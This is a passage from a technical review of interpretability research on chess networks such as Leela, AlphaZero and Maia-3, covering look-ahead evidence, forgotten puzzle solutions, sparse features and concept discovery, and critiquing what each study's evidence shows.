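The filters made such high accuracy possible by removing puzzles in which the opponent had several reasonable replies and those in which the network would not have found the follow-up when its turn came. The random network shows that the probe couldn't find the follow-up by itself, but it is a weak control. Ordinary chess knowledge, such as which squares are good for attacking a king, would also help to guess the follow-up. A trained network that couldn't solve the puzzles would have been a stricter comparison.

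All the effects were weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the reply landed on a different square from the key move. In those puzzles, cutting the link in head 12 had less effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights. The link therefore seems to matter mainly for sacrifices.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied these methods to later moves in the same network. Cruz sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land, because averages over all puzzles hide large differences. The table shows how much the player's later move matters, depending on the destinations of the last three plies:

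| Destinations | What happens | Effect of patching the last destination |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
| A, B, C | All three moves go to different squares | Moderate |
| A, C, C | The player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | Weak |

The knight sacrifice on g6 belongs in the first row. The same order held when the last of the three plies was the third or fifth of the puzzle, and partly held when it was the seventh. In some puzzles, head 12 in layer 12 also passed information from the fifth ply's destination square to the first's. The seventh ply seems to be near the limit, since patching its destination square had only a small effect and a probe predicted the square only slightly better from the trained network than from a random one. Cruz counts plies as moves, so the claim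 that the network looks "up to seven moves ahead" refers to the player's fourth move.

Merely memorising common two-move combinations wouldn't obviously lead the network to use the same link at different depths. But one type of puzzle contradicts the rule for when head 12 is active, and Cruz worked out the rule from the same puzzles that support it. The network also seems to rely on different heads for different goals. Head 12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, and head 17 in the same layer matters more when it doesn't.

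Jenner and colleagues had tested only one line of play at a time. Cruz looked for positions in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and in which each move had its own clear continuation. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the destination square of the follow-up move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move.

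This suggests that the network represents both lines in the same forward pass. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them. A policy's probabilities add up to 1, so anything that lowers the probability of one of two leading moves will usually raise the probability of the other, even if the network evaluates them separately. Each group in this experiment also had only 36 to 111 puzzles. Cruz acknowledges that none of the experiments can settle whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

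### Reading a move from every layer

These experiments mostly examine puzzles that the network solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* studies the same network's failures by finding which move it would choose after each layer. The researchers remove what the later layers would add, keep those layers' rescaling steps, and feed the result into the usual policy output. They don't train a new decoder for each layer, because it would learn to reproduce the network's final choice and could hide the disagreements they are looking for.

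They then had the layers play each other, with 400 games for each pair. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14:

| Move read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input encoding, before layer 0 | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

The last three layers account for 1,151 of the 1,917 points gained, while layers 6 to 10 add only 89.

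One of the paper's puzzles resembles the example from Jenner and colleagues. Black sacrifices a knight on g3, a white pawn takes it, and a rook gives checkmate on h6. The network solves this puzzle, but its preferred move changes several times on the way:

| Layer | Preferred move | Probability of that move | Probability of the knight sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Queen to f2 | 24% | 7% |
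| 3 | Queen takes on d2 | 26% | 8% |
| 6 | Knight to g3 | 27% | 27% |
| 9 | Queen to g1, check | 49% | 19% |
| 12 | Rook to h6 | 52% | 28% |
| 14 | Knight to g3 | 88% | 88% |

These readings may not faithfully reflect what an inner layer has computed. Playing strength rises with the layer's depth, so the readings aren't arbitrary. Changing one detail of the rescaling altered the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. But training fitted the policy output only to the last layer's activations, so an earlier layer may contain useful information in a form that the policy output can't use.

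The patching results suggest that part of the sharp rise at the end may come from converting existing information into a choice of move. The destination of the follow-up move already matters a great deal in layer 10, yet the moves read from that layer have a rating of only 1082.

The rook move at layer 12 may have a similar explanation. Rook to h6 is the right follow-up, but it loses if Black plays it first. The activations may represent it as a later move, while the policy output can only score it as a candidate for the current move.

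### Solutions that disappear

In many puzzles, the right first move is the top choice at some inner layer but not in the final output. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. They found 8,648 after applying filters like those of Jenner and colleagues and requiring the full network to find the rest of the solution once the right moves had been played. By comparison, the network solved 23,601 puzzles that passed similar filters. The researchers also found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks.

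A correct top choice at an inner layer needn't come from look-ahead. In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate in two by giving up the queen to capture on f1. This move ranks first after layer 0, with a probability of 46%, but four captures by the queen together have 98%. The early layers favour captures in general, and one of these happens to be right. Of the solutions in the forgotten puzzles, 78% begin with a capture and 77% with a check, so early layers could often favour the right move by chance.

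The researchers therefore repeated the tests from Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes predicted the follow-up's destination with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In the queen sacrifice, cutting the link in head 12 lowered the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead still supports the right move in that puzzle, even though the network doesn't choose it.

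A further test measured how often an inner layer's solution needs look-ahead. The researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had found signs of look-ahead and the right move was still the top choice after layer 13. They then cut links and checked whether it stayed on top:

| What they cut | Right move lost the top place |
|---|---|
| The link in head 12 of layer 12 | 29.9% |
| The same head's other 4,095 weights | 9.8% |
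| The largest of those other weights | 5.8% |
| The link in head 12 and a similar one in layer 13 | 44.4% |

Look-ahead is therefore necessary in a large minority of these puzzles, and perhaps in more, because the information may also travel by other routes. But the test covers less than a quarter of the forgotten puzzles, and in more than half of them the right move is no longer the top choice after layer 13. The results show that look-ahead still works in forgotten puzzles as a group, but not that it found the solution in each one.

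### What the value output recognises

Leela's value output seems to provide more evidence that the network has the answer. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the policy chooses. To make this comparison, however, the researchers ran the network again on the positions after each move. At the puzzle position itself, the value output usually doesn't indicate a win:

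| | Chance of winning at the puzzle position | Chance of winning after the right move |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 21.6% | 75.6% |
| Solved puzzles | 63.0% | 88.6% |

In the queen sacrifice, the chance rises from 1.4% to 99.8% once Black has taken on f1. The 97.0% therefore measures what the network can recognise after one move has been played for it. Searchless players get similar help when they evaluate every possible next position. In the original forward pass, the policy and value outputs both tend to miss the win.

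### Why the last layers change the move

In the forgotten puzzles, 87% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, but the network chooses a quiet move in 68% of cases. The researchers suspected that the last layers had learned to favor safer moves, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions.

To measure such preferences, they used Stockfish 8's hand-written terms, such as king safety and threats. If π(m) is the probability that a layer gives move m, its preference for a concept c is the average change that its moves would cause:

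Δc = Σₘ π(m) · (c after m − c now)

Suppose a layer gives 70% probability to a move that improves the player's king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 20. Its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1. Over 10,000 positions from engine games, the early and middle layers favoured threatening the opponent and attacking the enemy king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

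This is only a correlation, so the researchers also tried to change the preference directly. They calculated which direction in the activations makes the network care more about reducing the opponent's threats, then moved the activations the opposite way:

h′ = h + α · n · v

Here v is the direction, n is the average size of the activations in that layer, and α is the strength of the change. Setting α to −0.5 in layer 13 worked best. They chose this setting on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. They then applied the change to the forgotten puzzles, leaving out the few that were also in the general set, and the network solved 71.7% of them.

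In the general set, repeated tests on puzzles that weren't used to choose the strength of the change gave a similar gain, from 88.6% solved to 92.4%. Changes in random directions helped much less, so a preference for cautious moves does seem to be one cause of the failures. But the same change also solved 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover solutions that were found in earlier layers and then lost. It makes the network more likely to choose attacking moves, which are usually the answer to a puzzle. This doesn't necessarily improve its play in ordinary games. Training on puzzle solutions made the Leela network in *Beyond Search-Imitation* much weaker.

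The direction might also simply favour captures and checks, which begin most of the solutions. Concepts closely tied to these moves did tend to be more effective for steering. But the concept of the opponent's threats worked better than this relationship predicted, so a preference for captures and checks explains only part of the result.

Leela's training target does not explain the lost solutions. When the researchers ran the search used in Leela's self-play training on each forgotten puzzle, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution. Layer 13 was closer to this target than the final output in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. The last layer adds about 600 Elo points in games. It improves most of the network's choices but makes it miss some unusual sacrifices.

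### Is it search?

Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead, and they reserve the word "search" for comparing several lines of play. Cruz's experiment with two first moves provides some evidence of such comparison, but a search also has to consider different replies by the opponent. The puzzles can't show whether the network does this, because the filters kept only puzzles with one likely reply. The experiments identify where future moves land and some of their consequences, but they don't show that the network represents the complete positions that would arise, as a search does.

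A broad definition of search could include what the network does, but its reliability is very different from an engine's. The researchers in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* ran the full Leela engine on the forgotten puzzles with searches of different sizes:

| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles with the right first move |
|---|---|
| 1 (the policy alone) | 0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
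| 128 | 92.0% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

The zero follows from the definition of a forgotten puzzle. The next row is more informative, because a search of only eight positions finds more than half of the missing moves. Roughly 2,000 of the forgotten puzzles are mates in two, and even a plain three-ply minimax search would find all of those mates.

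## Finding concepts that nobody named in advance

A probe can detect a concept only if a researcher has labelled examples of it. McGrath and colleagues tested AlphaZero for about 200 concepts, and warned that this approach could miss concepts they had left off the list. These may be the most interesting ones, because a program that plays better than any person may rely on ideas that people have never named.

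Other methods start from the activations and look for structure in them. Some split the activations into recurring parts, which a person then tries to interpret. Another method compares the lines that AlphaZero's search selected with those it rejected.

### Factors in AlphaZero's activations

McGrath and colleagues tried a simple method of this kind, called non-negative matrix factorisation. They collected activations from 10,000 positions for each of AlphaZero's 20 blocks. Every square has 256 activations, none of them negative. The method looks for 36 patterns, or factors, that can be added together to approximate the activations z of any square:

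z ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + ω₃₆f₃₆

Each factor f is a list of 256 numbers that stays the same for all squares and positions, while the weights ω change from square to square. Suppose there were only three activations and two factors, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). A square with activations (4, 3, 5) would have weights of 2 and 3, because 2 × (2, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (4, 3, 5). Neither factors nor weights can be negative, so one factor can't cancel another, which makes the factors more likely to represent separate parts.

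To interpret a factor, the researchers drew its weights on the board. One factor in the first block marked squares that the player's pieces could reach diagonally in one direction, up to three squares away. One in the third block counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help work out exchanges. Another seemed to mark good moves, such as capturing an undefended queen.

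McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the factors in later blocks. They may have chosen the wrong number of factors, or the later ones may be too complex to understand without tracing how earlier blocks produce them. Drawing the weights on a board also assumes that the activations for the square e4 relate to e4, which AlphaZero's design encourages but doesn't guarantee. The interpretations they did offer held in most of the 50 random positions shown for each factor, but they considered these provisional until someone tested them quantitatively.

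### Replacing a layer with sparse features

Matrix factorisation describes 256 activations with 36 factors. Sparse methods instead use many more features than there are activations, but allow only a few to be active at once. They are based on the theory, called superposition, that a network can store more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Even if a single neuron responds to several unrelated things as a result, a sparse feature might respond to only one.

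*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* applies this idea to a 15-layer Leela network. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between squares, and a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. The researchers trained a sparse substitute for each part.

The substitute for the feed-forward part is a transcoder. It takes the 1,024 numbers x that describe a square and predicts what the feed-forward part would output:

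z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

The first line calculates 16,384 feature activations, keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. The second adds up the output vectors of those 30 features, each multiplied by its activation. Suppose there were only four features, with activations of 0.2, 1.5, 0.9 and −0.3, and the transcoder kept two. The output would be 1.5 times the second feature's vector plus 0.9 times the third's, plus a constant.

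The attention part needs a different substitute, because its output for one square depends on the others. The researchers used low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. Each Lorsa feature has its own attention weights A, and reads a single number from each square instead of a long vector. Its activation on square i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one square j, so if a feature is active on h7, researchers can check whether the information came from a bishop on d3. Each layer again has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on a square.

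The substitutes are approximations. They explained more than 60% of the variation in every part's output and did worst on attention in the middle layers, so the features may miss some of what the network computes.

### Ratings and rule checks

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored features and ordinary neurons from 1 to 5 for consistency and complexity. Consistency was whether the squares where a feature was most active had something in common, and complexity was how complicated that shared element was.

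| | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Feed-forward neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The sparse features were much easier to interpret than the neurons. The Lorsa features might have scored higher if the players had seen which squares contributed to them, but the researchers hid this so that the players couldn't tell the feature types apart.

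People can see patterns where there are none, so the researchers also wrote rules for selected features and had a computer check how well each rule matched its feature. Precision is the share of a feature's active squares that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of rule-satisfying squares where the feature is active.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight is on the square | 100% | 100% |
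| The player's pawn can capture a piece there | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The network's chosen move ends there | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| The queen there can be exchanged for the enemy queen | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A check will cost the player the rook or queen there | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| The enemy queen threatens mate in one there | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| The network's chosen move starts there | 88.0% | 1.7% |

Simple facts about the board passed easily, while tactical ideas did worse. In the last row, the most extreme case, the feature would be active on only 17 of 1,000 starting squares, plus about two squares where the rule doesn't hold.

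The researchers attribute low recall mainly to feature splitting, in which the network or its substitute divides one human concept among several narrower features. A feature for knights on f3, for example, would have perfect precision under the rule "a knight is on the square" but low recall, because most knights are elsewhere. If this explanation is right, the rule correctly describes the 17 starting squares but doesn't identify what distinguishes them from the other 983, which may be a concept nobody has named.

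The researchers chose which features to test, so the table shows that some features have clear meanings but not how many do. Both percentages also depend on the researchers' decision to count a feature as active only when it exceeded 10% of its maximum.

### Why Leela hesitated over a mate in one

To find out what features do, the researchers changed them and watched the network's moves. If a feature has activation a and output vector w, they replaced the network's activations h at that point with

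h′ = h + α · a · w

Setting α to −1 removes the feature's contribution. They did this for every active feature in a position, kept those with the largest effects on a chosen move, and then measured how removing one feature changed later ones. They call the resulting map of connected features a reasoning pathway.

The main example is a position where White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. A bishop on d3 protects the queen there, so the king can't take it. Black's rook on f7 can't either, because Black's knight on g7 is in the way. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. It gave a higher probability, 35.8%, to taking the knight with a pawn, and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7.

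Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carried information from the bishop's square to h7. Cutting these links lowered the probability of mate from 28.8% to 23.4%. Setting α to −2 for the features reduced it to 0.7%, but this overstates how much the network depends on them. A setting of −2 subtracts each feature's contribution twice, reversing it instead of just removing it.

Another feature marked squares that an enemy rook defends along a rank. It was correctly active on g7 and inactive on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the probability of mate fell to 9.3%. A later feature that marks squares where the queen can give mate became 31.5% less active. This is good evidence that the network uses the first feature to represent the rook's defence, because marking h7 as defended had the effect expected if the rook really defended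 it.

The network's hesitation is harder to explain. The researchers found that it depended on White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate:

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed from the board | Pawn feature removed from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

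They conclude that the network overvalued White's solid defence and so gave too little weight to an immediate win. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found similar caution in the last layers of the same kind of network.

However, the table has a simpler explanation. The pawn on g2 protects White's queen on h3. Without the pawn, taking the knight on g7 leaves the queen undefended, so removing the pawn does make the main alternative to mate worse. The network may have responded sensibly to a different position, which would reveal little about its mistake in the original one.

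The researchers' other tests don't rule this out. Removing the pawn feature weakened a later feature for exchanging queens by 37%, which fits their explanation. But suppressing the exchange feature raised the probability of mate by only 3.6 points, compared with 62 points for the pawn feature, so most of the pawn feature's effect must come through something other than the exchange feature.

The example is also unusual because the network found the right move in 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles. Pathways from this position may not be typical of how it handles such puzzles.

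### Pathways for competing moves

The researchers then compared the pathways of the network's top two moves across many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of features the two sets shared by the number of distinct features in the sets combined. If the sets share 13 features, for example, the overlap is 13/187, or 7%.

| Positions | Average overlap |
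|---|---|
| All | 7.05% |
| One move at least 80 percentage points ahead | 1.63% |
| Top two moves within 20 points | 8.39% |
| Both moves by the same piece | 13.7% |
| Expected for randomly chosen features | 0.17% |

When the network strongly preferred one move, removing a feature from one move's pathway changed later features on that pathway by an average of 67.1%, but features on the other move's pathway by 1.8%. The researchers interpret this as parallel reasoning about different moves.

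Some of this separation follows from how the policy output works. It scores each move by its starting square and destination, so moves between different squares have to use different information by the last layer. The researchers found that influence concentrated on those squares in later layers. Separate pathways also don't show that the network compares the moves with each other, and Cruz's experiments on alternative lines left that question open too.

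One pathway does support the earlier evidence for look-ahead. In the puzzle where White sacrifices a knight on g6 and then gives mate with a rook on h4, features for a rook attack were active on h4, and a Lorsa feature in layer 14 carried the information back to g6. Jenner and colleagues had found this connection by deciding in advance to examine the destination square of the follow-up move. The sparse features revealed it without that choice, although the researchers already knew what earlier work had found in the position.

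In a more difficult example, the network gave 42.7% to a knight sacrifice on e5, the only move that kept White's advantage. The pathway included opening a file for a rook, preparing a queen check on f7 and developing a bishop. It did not explicitly include how the knights work together on c3, which the researchers considered relevant. They could notice this omission because they already understood the sacrifice, but they would have had nothing to compare the pathway with in a position that nobody understood.

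### Features on individual squares in Maia-3

Monroe and colleagues trained a similar transcoder on an early version of Maia-3, the Chessformer that predicts human moves. The transcoder covers the feed-forward parts of two neighbouring layers, and features from the first layer can contribute to the output of the second.

Each feature is active on particular squares, not just in particular positions, which makes it easier to interpret. For example, in positions that otherwise seem unrelated, the active square may always hold a knight pinned by a bishop.

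Monroe and colleagues described the first 20 of the features in each layer. The numbering is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample and a better guide to the typical feature than a selection of the clearest ones. Among the first layer's features were:

- a square where the player can advance a pawn to attack a bishop
- an enemy knight or bishop on the edge of the board, pinned to a rook
- a square that pawns of both colours control
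- an enemy king in danger of mate on its back rank

They could not interpret two of the first layer's 20 features, and they had more trouble with the second layer. One feature they described was active either on a rook in the corner or on a square where a central pawn could move. These look like two unrelated meanings, which sparse features are supposed to separate.

The sample is more representative of these two layers than of the whole network. Monroe and colleagues chose the layers partly because their features had been the easiest to interpret in early tests. They also based their descriptions on the squares where each feature was most active, without measuring precision or recall, so a description may not fit when a feature is only weakly active.

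### Scoring the methods against known facts

Sparse methods are hard to check because nobody has a complete list of a network's real features. Board games provide at least a partial list, since predicting moves well requires tracking where the pieces are. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024), Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features, on language models that had learned chess and Othello from written games. They then checked the features against facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3".

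Their first score, coverage, finds the one feature that best matches each fact and averages the results. It measures a match with F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. In the Leela table, the feature for pawn captures would have an F1 of 0.92, while the one for the starting squares of moves would have an F1 of only 0.03, despite its 88% precision.

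Coverage therefore penalises feature splitting. The second score, board reconstruction, penalises it less because it measures how much of the board can be recovered from all the features that reliably indicate some fact, taken together. If ten features each detect a knight on f3 in different circumstances, none has high recall, but together they may detect the knight every time.

The sparse features recovered less of the board than linear probes did, so information can be present in a network and still be missing from its sparse features. If the method misses some piece locations, it may well also miss concepts that nobody can check. Sparse features aren't worse for every purpose, though, because a sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe, learns without labels.

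### Concept vectors from AlphaZero's search

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They compared the lines its search preferred with those it rejected, rather than trying to explain all of its activations, because an unfamiliar idea might be what makes the preferred line better.

They represented a concept as a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same point in a rejected line. The method solves this problem:

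minimise Σ |vᵢ|, so that v · z⁺ₜ is greater than v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

The concept has to be more strongly present throughout the preferred line, and its vector should use as few activations as possible. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, and a computer can find it reliably.

Suppose a layer has three activations and each line has two steps:

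| Step | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 3) | (2, 0, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 2) | (2, −1, 0) |

Suppose also that the preferred line must score at least 1 point more at each step. The weights (0, −1, −1) meet this requirement, and their absolute values add up to 2. The weights (0.5, 0, 0) also meet it, but their total is only 0.5, so the method chooses them. In this example, the concept is whatever the first activation measures.

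Finding such a vector proves very little by itself. AlphaZero has 16,384 activations per block, and a pair of lines supplies only a few comparisons. Some weighted combination of activations will therefore almost always separate the two lines, even if the difference it picks up is incidental, such as where one pawn stands. Schut and colleagues needed a way to discard most of the candidate vectors.

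### Filters for teachability and novelty

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected positions that strongly express it, called prototypes. They then trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which did not yet choose the final version's moves in these positions, to match the final version's policy on some of the prototypes. This training should also increase agreement between the two versions on prototypes the earlier one hasn't seen if the vector represents a real concept, but not if it reflects an accident.

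The second filter removes concepts that people probably know already. The researchers ran positions from human games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set of directions, and kept the concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuilt it more accurately.

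As a simplified example, take a concept vector of (3, 4). If activations from human games vary only along the first axis, they can reproduce the 3 but not the 4, which leaves an error of 4. If activations from AlphaZero's games vary only along the second axis, the error is 3. The concept passes because the error is smaller for AlphaZero's games.

This test measures novelty indirectly, using AlphaZero's representation of human games rather than what people understand. Players may know an idea well but rarely get a chance to use it, or avoid it because it is too risky for someone who can't calculate like a machine. A concept that passes the test is therefore unusual in human play, but not necessarily unknown to players.

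### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts that remained. Four leading grandmasters took part, in three phases:

1. They solved puzzles made from a concept's prototypes, without help.
2. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles.
3. They solved new puzzles from the same concepts.

They received no name or verbal explanation for any concept, so they had to work out from the examples what the positions had in common, much as the student network did. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

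All four players did better in the third phase than in the first. The puzzles in the third phase had new positions, so the players could not have improved by remembering the solutions.

The result is still weak evidence that the four grandmasters learned these particular concepts. If the lessons had no effect, and each player was as likely to get better as worse, all four would improve by luck one time in 16. Individual gains are uncertain too, because grandmasters have time for only a few puzzles. If a player had a constant 30% chance of solving each puzzle, their scores on two sets of 12 would typically differ by about 19 percentage points by luck alone.

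Practice is a more serious problem, because it could raise scores without any luck. By the third phase, the players were used to the format and expected surprising moves. They had also seen many of AlphaZero's choices and may have learned its general preferences, such as giving up material for active pieces. The score measured agreement with AlphaZero, so learning these preferences would have raised it even if the players had learned nothing about the concept behind each puzzle.

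The study had no control group to separate these explanations. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before attempting the same final set. If they had improved just as much, the concepts would not have been the cause. The student networks provide some support for the concepts' role, because they show that prototypes of a concept share something learnable. But a network can train on the same examples many times, and may learn something different from them than a grandmaster who sees them once.

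The researchers published a later version as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). Its statement of significance, which Bownds (2025) quotes in *An example of AI representing concepts outside the current sphere of human knowledge*, describes the transfer of "machine-unique knowledge" to grandmasters as shown. The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that strong players agreed with AlphaZero more often on unusual positions after studying its solutions to similar ones.

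### Different standards of success

These methods are hard to rank because each has its own test of whether it has found a concept:

| Method | What counts as success | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | A person recognises a pattern on the board | A coincidence in the positions shown |
| Sparse features with rule checks | The rule holds wherever the feature is active | A rule that is too broad |
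| Reasoning pathways | Changing a feature changes the move as expected | Activations that never occur in normal play |
| Scores on board games | The features recover known facts | Features that record the board but no ideas about play |
| Concept vectors | Networks and people agree with AlphaZero more often on new positions | Practice, or familiarity with AlphaZero's style |

Only the last method tries to establish that a concept is new. The others are better at showing what a feature means, but their tests favour familiar ideas. A researcher can write a rule for a pin or a mating threat because chess players already have words for them. A feature that represented an unknown idea would probably match none of the rules researchers tried and be marked "not interpretable".

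Teaching by example avoids this problem, since a player can learn to find the right move without being able to explain it. But the concept still has no description, so nobody can check whether two grandmasters who found the same move had learned the same concept.
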